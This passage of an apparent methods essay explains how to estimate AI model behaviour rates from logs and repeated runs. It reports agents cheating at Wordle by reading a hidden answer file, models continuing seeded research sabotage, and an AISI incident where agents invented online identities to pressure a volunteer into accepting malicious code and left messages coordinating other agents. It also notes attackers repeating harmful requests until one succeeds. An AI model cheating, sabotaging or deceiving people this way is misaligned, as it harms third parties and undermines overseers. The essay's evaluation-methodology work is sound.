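Early differences like this explain how outcomes can change, but most probably don't change them. Devstral-2 with nano-agent would solve an estimated 49.1% of the problems on all five attempts, even though its runs also diverged early.

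A smaller experiment shows how the variation is spread over tasks. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, repeated a test of the model GLM-5.1 five times. The test had 16 programming scenarios, each with a neutral simulated user and a rude one, which makes 32 cases:

| Passes out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

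Half the cases passed on some attempts and failed on others, but the agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. That score averages the pass rate with five other measures, and cases that happen to fail in one repeat partly offset others that happen to pass. Some of the 15 cases with perfect records may be less reliable than they look, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five attempts.

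Single runs are still common in published tests. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 combinations of model and agent software on 107 planning problems, and its main results for 13 of the 14 combinations come from a single run.

### Two ways to succeed half the time

Researchers use two measures to describe repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If a model's chance of success on task $i$ is $p_i$ and the attempts are independent, then over $N$ tasks

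$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^k.$$

Nobody knows $p_i$ exactly. With $m$ recorded attempts at each task, of which $c_i$ succeed, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate both measures by counting the ways to choose $k$ of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[1-\frac{\binom{m-c_i}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

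Two models can each succeed on half of all attempts even if one has a 50% chance on every task and the other always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| Model | One attempt | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The erratic model and the consistent one would produce the same mixture of passes and failures in a log with one attempt at each task, because each has a 50% chance of passing a task drawn at random. Two attempts at each task would be enough to reveal the difference, because the erratic model would pass both on 25% of tasks and the consistent one on 50%.

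Real agents fall between these extremes. DeepSWE-preview, with R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, had a one-attempt success rate of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of problems at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If its chance of success were 34.4% on every problem, the last two figures would be 88% and 0.5%.

The right measure depends on the use, as Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. A programmer who can check each attempt and discard the bad ones benefits from a high pass@k, but a company that lets an agent process refunds unattended needs a high pass^k.

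An attacker who can repeat a harmful request needs only one compliant answer. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 65%. In Larsen's study, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request produced at least one compliant answer, and for half of these an attacker would need no more than about two attempts on average.

### More prompts or more repeats

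Someone who wants to estimate an average more precisely can test more prompts or repeat the same ones. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$ be the variance of the success chances $p_i$ across prompts, and $\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}$ the average variance between answers to the same prompt. In the nested model of the refusal log, the user and conversation effects make up $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$, and the sampling noise is $\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}$.

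Averaging $k$ independent answers to one prompt reduces the repeat variance to $\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}/k$ but leaves the prompt variance alone. Averaging over $n$ randomly drawn prompts then divides both by $n$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{nk}.$$

Doubling the number of prompts halves both terms, but doubling the repeats halves only the second. So if a new prompt takes no more resources than another answer to an old one, adding prompts is always at least as good as adding repeats.

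The results from Podivilov and colleagues show how much this can matter. Their pass counts give a repeat variance of about 0.128. The 32 observed pass rates have a variance of 0.100, but $0.128/5$ of that is leftover repeat noise, so the prompt variance is about 0.074. These are rough estimates, since there are only 32 cases and each scenario appears twice. For the pass rate on programming tasks of this kind in general, they imply:

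| Design | Agent runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 tasks, 1 attempt each | 32 | 8.0 points |
| 32 tasks, 5 attempts each | 160 | 5.6 points |
| 80 tasks, 2 attempts each | 160 | 4.2 points |
| 160 tasks, 1 attempt each | 160 | 3.6 points |
| 32 tasks, unlimited attempts | – | 4.8 points |

Even unlimited repeats of the original 32 cases would be less informative than one attempt at each of 160 cases.

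Repeats become worthwhile when new prompts are expensive. A new programming task, for instance, needs a suitable code repository and a way to check the result. If preparing a task costs $c_{\text{task}}$ and each attempt costs $c_{\text{run}}$, a budget $B$ pays for $n = B/(c_{\text{task}} + k\,c_{\text{run}})$ tasks. The variance is then

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{k}\right)\left(c_{\text{task}} + k\,c_{\text{run}}\right).$$

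Multiplying out the brackets leaves one term that grows with $k$, $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}\,c_{\text{run}}\,k$, and one that shrinks, $\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}\,c_{\text{task}}/k$. The total is smallest when they are equal:

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{task}}}{c_{\text{run}}}}.$$

With the variances above, if preparing a task takes as many resources as ten attempts, the best number of attempts per task is about four. If it takes as many as one attempt, the formula gives 1.3, and one attempt per task is slightly better than two. One attempt is also best when the formula gives a result below 1.

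The calculation changes if the analyst cares only about the prompts already in hand, as when a developer compares two versions of an agent on a fixed benchmark. The prompt term then disappears, and repeats are the only way to improve precision. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs needed per agent to detect a true difference $\Delta$ in this situation, when $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs:

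$$n_{\text{runs}} \ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, the two $z$ values add up to 2.8. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs per agent over all 500 problems, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

Those runs would not show how the agents compare on other software problems. DeepSWE-preview's standard deviation of 1.5 points with R2E-Gym implies a repeat variance of about $500 \times 0.015^2 = 0.11$, roughly half the total variance of 0.226. The other half is prompt variance. If the 500 problems were a random sample of a wider class, prompt variance would leave an error of about 1.5 points in the estimated success rate for that class, even after unlimited runs on the same problems.

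An analyst with a log rarely needs repeated requests to estimate a rate, because the log usually contains plenty of prompts. But the 10,000 requests in the refusal example don't show whether the model always refuses the same 12% of requests or has a 12% chance of refusing any of them. Replaying 1,000 of the requests once, in fresh conversations, would help settle this. The model would refuse about 120 of them in both the log and the replay if its refusals were consistent, and about 14 if every request had the same chance. The replay would need the same temperature and system prompt, including the original date if the template contains one.

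## How earlier events change later behaviour

Replaying a logged request in a fresh conversation removes everything the model saw before that request. Many logged requests arrive partway through a conversation, and an agent may begin a task with notes from earlier tasks. If that history affects what the model does, neighbouring log entries are not independent, and a rate of behaviour measured from them applies only to traffic with similar histories.

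### Carryover within a conversation

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly models repeat themselves in conversations built from existing test questions. Three open models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, each held 100 conversations of 20 turns on each of six question sets. The sets test for refusal, hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a factual question) and sycophancy. In one sycophancy set the user gives a right answer but doubts it, and in the other the user insists on a wrong one.

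The researchers treated each behaviour as a two-state chain, like the flattery example, and calculated its trace. The trace is the chance that the behaviour, if present, continues on the next turn, plus the chance that, if absent, it stays absent. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, a refusal followed a refusal 89% of the time and a compliant answer followed a compliant answer 70% of the time, which gives a trace of 1.59. If each answer does not depend on the one before, the trace is 1. The trace minus 1 is the chain's second eigenvalue, which equals the correlation between successive answers.

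| Behaviour | Question set | Trace | 100 successive answers count as | Trace after shuffling | Trace with the current question held fixed (Llama only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 26 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Refusal | SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 27 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Sycophancy | User doubts a right answer | 1.33 | 50 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy | User insists on a wrong answer | 1.14 | 75 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
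| Hallucination | Natural Questions | 1.13 | 77 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination | TriviaQA | 1.12 | 79 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

The fourth column applies the effective-sample-size formula for a two-state chain to one very long conversation. At a correlation of 0.59, an analyst who treated 100 successive answers as independent would report a standard error for the refusal rate about half as large as it should be. For hallucination, the standard error would be about 11% too small.

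Two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, gave similar results, with traces ranging from 1.02 to 1.14 for hallucination and from 0.99 to 1.40 for sycophancy. Simhi and colleagues left out refusal for these models because filters around the services also block requests.

### Carryover or similar questions

Some of this persistence comes from how the questions were arranged. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other to keep each conversation on one topic, so even a model with no access to earlier turns would tend to refuse several requests in a row.

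In an invented example, half of all conversations are about explosives and half are about baking. The model refuses 90% of requests about explosives and 10% of those about baking, and its earlier answers don't influence later ones. A conversation with one refusal is probably about explosives, so the next answer is also a refusal 82% of the time, and a compliant answer is likewise followed by another 82% of the time. The trace is 1.64, higher than any in the table, even though there is no carryover.

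Comparing answers further apart in a conversation helps distinguish carryover from the effect of a shared topic, just as it helped distinguish the flattery chain from the training-run effect. If each answer influences the next, a correlation of 0.64 between consecutive answers falls to about 0.01 between answers ten turns apart. If the topic is responsible, the correlation stays at 0.64. Twenty answers from one conversation would then carry only as much information as 1.5 independent answers, compared with 4.9 under carryover. An analyst who applied the chain formula to topic differences would therefore be too confident.

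She can avoid the problem by calculating a rate for each conversation and basing the standard error on how much these rates vary. This works under either explanation, as long as the conversations are independent. But the explanation matters to a developer who wants to know whether clearing a conversation's history would reduce refusals, because clearing it would end carryover without changing what the user is asking about.

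Simhi and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questions in random order. The traces for refusal fell from 1.59 and 1.57 to 1.04 and 1.09, so at least five-sixths of the excess over 1 disappeared. Question order affected how refusals clustered much more than how often they occurred. On SORRY-Bench, the average transition probabilities imply a long-run refusal rate of about 77% with similar questions together and 73% after shuffling.

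The researchers conclude that carryover depends on a coherent topic, and their result fits that explanation. But shuffling breaks up runs of similar questions as well as the topic, so a model with no carryover could produce the same result by giving similar answers to similar questions.

A further test held the current question fixed. The researchers cut the pool from as many as 5,000 questions to 200, so that the same question came up in several conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the questions that came up both after the model had shown the behaviour and after it had not. The traces were between 1.03 and 1.20, which is evidence that history has some real influence. The test also suggests that the questions account for most of the persistence in refusals, while more of the persistence in sycophancy seems to come from history. These comparisons are rough because the main results average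 three models and this test used one.

Even this test does not show that the model was reacting to its own previous answer. The earlier questions still differed, and a model might become more cautious after several harmful requests whether or not it had refused them.

When similar questions were grouped together, the same model also gave both kinds of answer to between 9% and 33% of repeated questions, depending on the question set. The researchers used greedy decoding, so random sampling cannot explain this. Rounding errors might explain some of it, since in Larsen's tests this model gave about 5% of harmful requests more than one label at temperature 0.

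Simhi and colleagues found that answers two and three turns back still helped to predict the next one, though much less than the most recent answer did. In a one-step chain, these earlier answers would add no information once the most recent one was known. Slowly changing topics or a longer memory would produce this pattern, and in both cases the effective sample sizes in the table are somewhat too large.

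The paper also proposes an explanation based on the models' internal activations. The researchers averaged the activations at the start of answers that showed a behaviour, did the same for answers that did not, and measured the angle between the two averages. Larger angles tended to accompany larger traces (rank correlation 0.78), and the paper describes models as "geometrically trapped" by their history. But shuffling the questions reduced the traces and barely changed the angles. For Llama on SORRY-Bench, the angle was 67 degrees before shuffling and 69 after. A wide angle between the activations for refusing and complying is therefore not enough to keep a model refusing.

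Behaviour could persist more or less in real conversations than in these simulated ones. The researchers chose every question in advance, whereas a real user who gets a refusal may rephrase the request and get another refusal. Each simulated conversation on harmful requests also opened with an example of a refusal, which may have made refusals more common from the start.

### Conversations that settle into a pattern

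Over many turns, a conversation may drift towards a subject or style typical of the model, however it began. In 2025, for example, Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" state in conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's Kyle Fish, who set up such experiments, recalled in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that every conversation followed a very similar pattern, in which the models soon turned to consciousness and philosophy, then to elaborate expressions of gratitude, and ended in something like spiritual bliss. Anthropic wrote in its report, as quoted by Nautilus, that it had not intentionally trained for this behaviour.

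Researchers call such a state an attractor, a term from dynamical systems for a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points. If nearly every conversation reaches the same attractor, one long record is more representative, because its late turns resemble those of other conversations once the opening has lost its influence. Early turns lack this resemblance, so a log of short conversations could miss the pattern. Some of Anthropic's conversations lasted about seven turns, and in these the models discussed consciousness and thanked each other but typically finished before anything spiritual began.

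If there are several attractors, one long record becomes less representative. Each conversation settles into one of them, and its later turns contain little information about how often other conversations settle elsewhere. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on Anthropic's later report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from 200 conversations per model, each with 30 turns:

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
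|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | about 46% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |

The most common main topic accounts for 46% of the 200 conversations with Opus 4.6, so a single conversation would probably have a different one. The conversations contain 6,000 turns, but if each stays with one topic, they provide only 200 observations of which topic a conversation reaches. The standard error of the 46% figure is then 3.5 percentage points, and making every conversation ten times longer would not reduce it.

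Opus 4's 35% is not directly comparable with the 2025 result, which *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) puts at over 90% of self-conversations. One figure is the share of conversations whose main topic was consciousness, and the other is the share that went through the whole progression from philosophy to gratitude to symbols. The later experiment also differed in using several phrasings of its opening instruction.

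### Do different models have different attractors?

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in debates between models. Two models debated each of 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns, one arguing in favour and the other against. In some debates both sides were copies of the same model. The researchers converted every response into 384 numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the average for the topic, and compared where the debates ended.

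They report a separation score for each of eight models, with values from 1.50 to 4.08, and interpret anything above 1 as evidence that a model has its own region. The score divides the average squared distance between the endpoints of model $A$ and those of its nearest rival $B$ by the spread of $A$'s own endpoints. It can be rewritten as

$$S_A = \frac{W_A + W_B + d^2}{W_A},$$

where $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the two models' spreads, measured as average squared distances from their centres, and $d$ is the distance between the centres. The score exceeds 1 whenever the rival's endpoints vary at all, even if both models end in the same place. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2. Four of the eight models score less than that, so the reported values do not establish separate regions.

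Other figures in the paper are better evidence. The variance between the models' centres is 0.295, and the average variance within a model is 0.287. If all the models had the same tendencies and the 20 topics were independent, chance would produce a variance of only about 0.014 between the centres. The models therefore end in different places on average, but their endpoints overlap considerably. When Ko and Geiping group a two-dimensional version of the endpoints by model, a standard measure of clustering, which runs from −1 to 1, is only 0.07.

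Repeats of selected debates with three random seeds ended in similar regions. The same broad pattern appeared when both speakers had a neutral role, so it does not depend on assigning opposite sides. Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself, which was also its most common topic in Anthropic's experiment.

Whether a long debate is more representative than a short one depends on the model. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the spread between topics at the last turn was 60% of the spread at the first, so a late response from one debate was a better guide to the other debates than an early one. For Claude Haiku it was 149%, so late responses were a worse guide. The spread grew for five of the eight models. An attractor in the strict sense would shrink the spread, so for these five the word describes only the direction in which debates typically move.

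Where a model ends up also depends on the other speaker. When different models debated each other, their endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. The largest reduction in distance was 68%, for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, while the endpoints of Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash were slightly farther apart.

Ko and Geiping also estimated how far each model moved towards its partner, on a scale where 0 means staying at its own endpoint and 1 means reaching the partner's. Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.665. These values probably exaggerate the partners' influence, because a model's own endpoint varies between repeats and even a second debate with its own copy would tend to score above 0. The 23.6% figure does not have this problem, because unrelated repeats would leave the average distance about the same.

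A model's behaviour can change with who or what it talks to, even if the weights and the topics stay the same. A log of a model talking to copies of itself is therefore an uncertain guide to how it behaves with other models, and probably to how it behaves with people.

Models may also drift away from the character their developer gave them without settling into another. Ko and Geiping cite Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift within eight rounds when Meta's LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. They also cite work on the "Assistant Axis" (Lu and colleagues, 2026), a direction in a model's activations. Models move along it during long conversations, especially with vulnerable users or when reflecting on themselves.

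Drift, like flattery that builds up from the first turn, makes a rate depend on the length of conversations. If a model steps out of character on 1% of its first eight turns and 5% of later ones, the overall rate will be 1% in a log of eight-turn conversations and 4.2% in a log of 40-turn conversations. An analyst who reports the rate separately for early and late turns can recalculate the total for a different mix of lengths, if the users who hold long conversations are otherwise similar to the rest.

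### Agents that remember earlier tasks

A conversation normally doesn't affect a model's behaviour after it ends. But many agents keep notes or a running history from one task to the next, so a single discovery can affect everything they do afterwards.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) studied this with the word-guessing game Wordle. Agents had access to a simulated file system with the answer hidden in one of its files. Software recorded whenever an agent opened that file, so no person or other model had to judge whether it had cheated. In the main memory experiment, three models each played 20 series of ten games and remembered all the previous games in a series. Two other models never opened the file in this set-up.

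The models that cheated often needed several games to discover the opportunity. After an agent had cheated once, it almost always cheated again in the same series. Different topics could explain persistence in the simulated conversations, but they cannot explain it here because every series consisted of the same game. The agents probably kept cheating because finding the file takes exploration the first time, but an agent that remembers where it is can go straight to it.

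Roth and colleagues treat the repetition as a sign that the cheating was deliberate. The repetition does make an accident less likely, and the models sometimes acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them. But an agent with the location in memory has an easier task than one without it, so the rise in cheating doesn't necessarily mean the model has become more willing to cheat.

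As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent that has not yet cheated has a 10% chance of starting in each game, and once it starts, it cheats in every later game until the operator wipes its memory.

| Games between memory wipes | Share of games with cheating | Share of series with any cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 19% | 27% |
| 10 | 41% | 65% |
| 100 | 91% | over 99.9% |

The model's weights and its initial tendency to cheat are the same in every row. A developer who measured the 10% rate with a fresh agent for each game would badly underestimate cheating by agents with long memories. If nobody ever wiped the memory, every agent would eventually end up cheating in every game. Every endless record would then show a rate of 100%, so any one record would represent the others, but this rate would be useless to an operator who wipes the memory every three games.

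The right-hand column also depends on the length of a series, even though the agent follows the same rule in every game. Roth and colleagues use this measure for their main comparison of models, in which each model plays five series of three games in each environment. Their hack rates are therefore comparable only with rates from series of the same length.

Memory also reduces the effective sample size. In the invented example, 20 series of ten games provide about as much information on the share of games with cheating as 34 independent games would. The standard error is 8.4 percentage points, whereas treating all 200 games as independent would give 3.5.

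Researchers can test the influence of history more directly by writing the history themselves, because existing records that contain a bad action may come from the situations or models most prone to it. Anthropic used this approach for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the forum post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. It gave models partly completed work that already contained small actions compromising research, and measured how often they kept trying to compromise it. An early version of Mythos Preview did so in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

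These rates are far below the near-certain repetition in Wordle, so models do not automatically continue the behaviour in their history. The history's effect is the difference between each rate and the same model's rate on the same work without the earlier sabotage. Even a 3% rate could show carryover if the model otherwise almost never compromised research.

### Counting runs, actions or incidents

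When agents can affect one another, an earlier event may influence agents that have no memory of it. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 shows how this complicates counting. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

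The 19 actions are a poor basis for estimating a rate because AISI traced most of them to a single sustained line of activity by one agent. An agent that is already trying to deceive someone may take several further actions for the same purpose. Counting affected runs avoids this repetition and gives 10 out of 122, or 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 14% if the runs are independent.

That figure combines models with very different results:

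| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The overall rate of 8% depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If all seven models had received the same number of runs and each had kept its own rate, the overall rate would have been about 3.4%. For estimating Mythos 5's behaviour, its own rate of 9 in 43 is a better starting point.

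Even those 43 runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and other material. Later agents found and used these. An early run could therefore make unsanctioned behaviour more likely in a later run, even though the later agent started with no memory of the earlier one.

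The runs also shared causes. In some, a mistake in the task instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks this encouraged the behaviour but does not fully explain it, because agents sometimes acted this way even with correct instructions. A separate evaluation with better instructions and no leftover accounts might give a much lower rate, and the interval of 11% to 35% does not account for this.

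For rare events, the relative standard error of a rate is roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of independent events. If the 19 actions were independent, the error would be about 23% of the rate. It would be about 32% if only the ten runs were independent, 58% if the actions came from three unconnected chains of events, and 100% if they all grew out of one event. The precision of the same data therefore depends on how many of the actions or runs would have happened without the others.

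The problem grows with the number of agents. Suppose there are 20 deployments, each with 1,000 agents that share a message board. In one deployment, an agent posts a way to break the rules, and each of the others has a 60% chance of following it. In the other 19, no agent posts a way to break them and none does so. The average rate of rule-breaking across deployments is 3%, but the rate in any one deployment is either about 60% or zero.

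The correlation between two agents in the same deployment is about 0.59, so all 1,000 count as about 1.7 independent agents for estimating the 3%. Adding agents to the same board would hardly help, just as adding conversations from one training run hardly helps, but a second deployment with its own board would double the information.

Hundreds of agents in one incident are closer to a single observation than to hundreds of independent ones. They often run on the same weights and pursue the same goal, and one agent's message can become part of every other agent's history. In Ko and Geiping's debates, talking to each other made most pairs of different models more alike, and agents with the same weights start with more in common than those models did.

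The number of independent decisions in the incident depends on how the agents are connected. If most of them would have broken the rules without any message, that number is greater than one. Investigators can check for this by identifying which agents acted before they could have seen another agent's message. Those agents' actions are better evidence of what an isolated agent would do than the actions of agents that joined later.

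The records of a single incident can still show how a plan spread or which agents declined to join, and they prove that the behaviour is possible. AISI likewise says that the behaviour in its test was possible and sustained, but that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour would be elsewhere. To estimate that likelihood, an evaluator would have to repeat the whole set-up with new accounts, remove whatever earlier agents had left behind, and count each group of agents that could communicate as one trial.

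## Which interactions reach the log

The AI Security Institute knew how many times it had run its test, so it could count the runs with and without incidents. An analyst studying a deployed model usually knows less, because users, operators and privacy rules remove many interactions before she can read them. The interactions that remain may not resemble the ones removed.

### From the user to the analyst

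The sampling frame is the set of interactions that an analyst could have drawn. Suppose someone wants to ask ChatGPT about a medical symptom. If she uses a temporary chat, OpenAI keeps it out of her history and its training data and deletes it within about 30 days. If she has opted out of having her conversations used for training, OpenAI's researchers may leave them out of their studies too. A study of consumer use would also miss the question if she asked it through her employer's account or in another company's app that uses OpenAI's API. The study may also exclude the conversation if she deletes it afterwards or attaches a lab report that the researchers' tools cannot process.

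Analysts often cannot read even the conversations that a company has stored. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied Microsoft's chatbot Bing Copilot using files that contained only automated labels and measurements, and they published no figure based on 200 users or fewer. Anthropic's Clio, a tool for summarising large numbers of conversations, omits topics that too few users raised. This protects privacy but can hide a rare behaviour.

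These losses bias a rate only if they are related to the behaviour. Let $\pi_i$ be the chance that conversation $i$ reaches the log, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the model refused in it and 0 otherwise. In a large log,

$$\bar y_{\text{log}} - \bar y = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\pi_i, y_i)}{\bar\pi}.$$

The error in the logged refusal rate depends on whether refusals are more or less likely than other conversations to reach the log, and a larger log does not reduce it. Suppose one conversation in ten is about a sensitive subject, and the model refuses 30% of those and 10% of the rest, for an overall refusal rate of 12%. If half of the sensitive conversations are temporary chats that never reach the log, the logged rate is 11.1%. If the log instead keeps only the conversations that a safety filter flags, and those are half of the sensitive ones and 1% of the others, the logged rate is 27%.

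Filtering by content has a similar effect in real data. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used WildChat, a collection of conversations that users shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models. One version of GPT-4o refused in 4.2% of its turns in a general sample and 10.4% in a sample limited to conversations with riskier opening messages. The standard public release of WildChat underrepresents riskier conversations because it leaves out those that moderation software flagged.

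Deletion needs particular care because users delete a conversation after seeing the answer, and may do so because of what the model did. Their other choices mostly depend on what they plan to ask.

### Different studies, different frames

Companies' studies of how people use their models leave out different interactions. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) used several million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The table compares their sampling frames with those of the OpenAI replay study and the Copilot study.

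| Study | Interactions it could draw | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT consumer plans, May 2024 to June 2025 | Business plans, users who opted out of training, self-declared minors, deleted conversations |
| Williams and colleagues | ChatGPT, August 2025 to March 2026 | Business customers, conversations with attachments |
| Handa and colleagues | Claude's Free and Pro plans | Business plans, API traffic |
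| Hicke and Tomlinson | Bing Copilot's English interface, April to September 2024 | Anyone active in the previous three months |

None of these frames covers everything the models did. The largest common gap is business and API traffic, which can differ greatly from consumer use. In a September 2025 report, Anthropic found that users delegated a whole task in 77% of sampled API transcripts, compared with about half of conversations in its Claude app. An analyst who applies a rate from the app to the API assumes that this difference does not affect the behaviour.

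### What WildChat represents

Researchers without access to a company's records often use WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson compared its users with 11,905 users of Bing Copilot, grouping both by the number of days each person was active. They measured how much the groups' mixtures of tasks differed using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixtures.

WildChat's mixture diverged by 0.34 from that of the least active Copilot users (1 to 10 days) and by 0.26 from that of the most active (26 days or more). For subject areas, the divergences were 0.28 and 0.19. Even among the least active users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat over-represents proficient "power users", probably because people reached it through Hugging Face, a website for AI developers.

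Many of the dataset's later entries resemble software calling an API more than real conversations. The researchers called a conversation templated if at least 100 conversations began with exactly the same 500 characters. 39% of the full dataset is templated, and a single template for a chatbot in a gaming group appears about 200,000 times. Most of the templated traffic arrived after September 2024, so the researchers used only earlier data for their main comparison. Templates therefore cannot explain most of the difference from Copilot.

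Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) report in *Bowling with ChatGPT* that nearly 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation, which seems to conflict with this account. But a WildChat "user" is an anonymized internet address, so one person on several networks counts as several users. Someone with long experience of chatbots could also have visited WildChat just once. The dataset can therefore over-represent skilled users even though it contains few long histories.

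Karnam and colleagues paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under European data-protection law and donate them. These conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in WildChat. Donors needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so they were not typical users either. But 300 WildChat users who met the same requirement averaged only 2.6 turns per conversation. A behaviour that tends to appear late in a conversation would therefore be rarer in WildChat than in the donated histories.

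Some datasets contain only conversations that people chose to publish. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations from public sharing links on five chatbot services. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 2.9% of the users' turns as toxic, compared with a published figure of 6.05% for WildChat. People may avoid publishing conversations that embarrass them, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that users of the five services are more polite. The dataset is also limited to shared conversations that had been archived, because the researchers found the links through internet archives.

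### Population trends and individual users

Between April and September 2024, simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Copilot conversations, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. These figures seem to show people learning to use a chatbot for more demanding work.

Hicke and Tomlinson tested this explanation by following individual users. They sampled about 250 users for each number of active days, from 1 up to 50 or more, and compared the first quarter of each user's active days with the last quarter. Message complexity, measured by sentence length, rose by 6% to 10%, and the task completion rate rose by 0% to 2%. The changes in the population were about 3 times larger, and the differences between users with different activity levels were about 10 times larger.

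The two kinds of change sometimes went in opposite directions. Messages per conversation rose in the population but fell over time among users with 11 to 25 active days.

New users account for most of the gap, since people who joined later already behaved differently in their first few days. The most active users also differed from the start, which suggests that learning over time does not alone explain their behaviour.

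A refusal rate can rise in the same way. Suppose a model refuses 10% of requests from its existing users and 16% from newcomers. As newcomers grow from none of the traffic to half, the overall rate rises from 10% to 13%, although nobody's rate has changed. A developer who saw only the monthly totals might wrongly conclude that the model had become stricter or that long use leads to more refusals. Comparing each user's early and late conversations would rule out an effect of long use, and comparing refusal rates for similar requests over time would help rule out a change in the model.

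The Copilot results are averages of fairly coarse measures, so changes in individual users may have cancelled out. But research on wording also suggests that habits form early. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found that WildChat users settled into regular ways of phrasing requests within their first few sessions, then started experimenting again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A new model can therefore change the requests it receives, and the old model's log will not contain that change.

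### Counting conversations or users

Heavy users affect the average as well as the trend. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) published ten people's conversations with an AI companion over up to 120 days. Two of the ten relationships account for 73% of the 27,218 messages.

Suppose the companion flattered its user in 10% of the messages in those two relationships and 2% in the other eight. The average per message would be 7.8%, and the average per user would be 3.6%. In general, if user $u$ has $n_u$ messages and a flattery rate of $r_u$,

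$$\text{average per message} - \text{average per user} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n_u, r_u)}{\bar n}.$$

The logging-error formula applies here, with message counts in place of logging chances. When messages are drawn at random, a person with ten times as many messages has ten times the influence on the average. This per-message average is appropriate for estimating how many flattering messages the company's servers will produce, while a per-user average describes what a randomly chosen person experiences.

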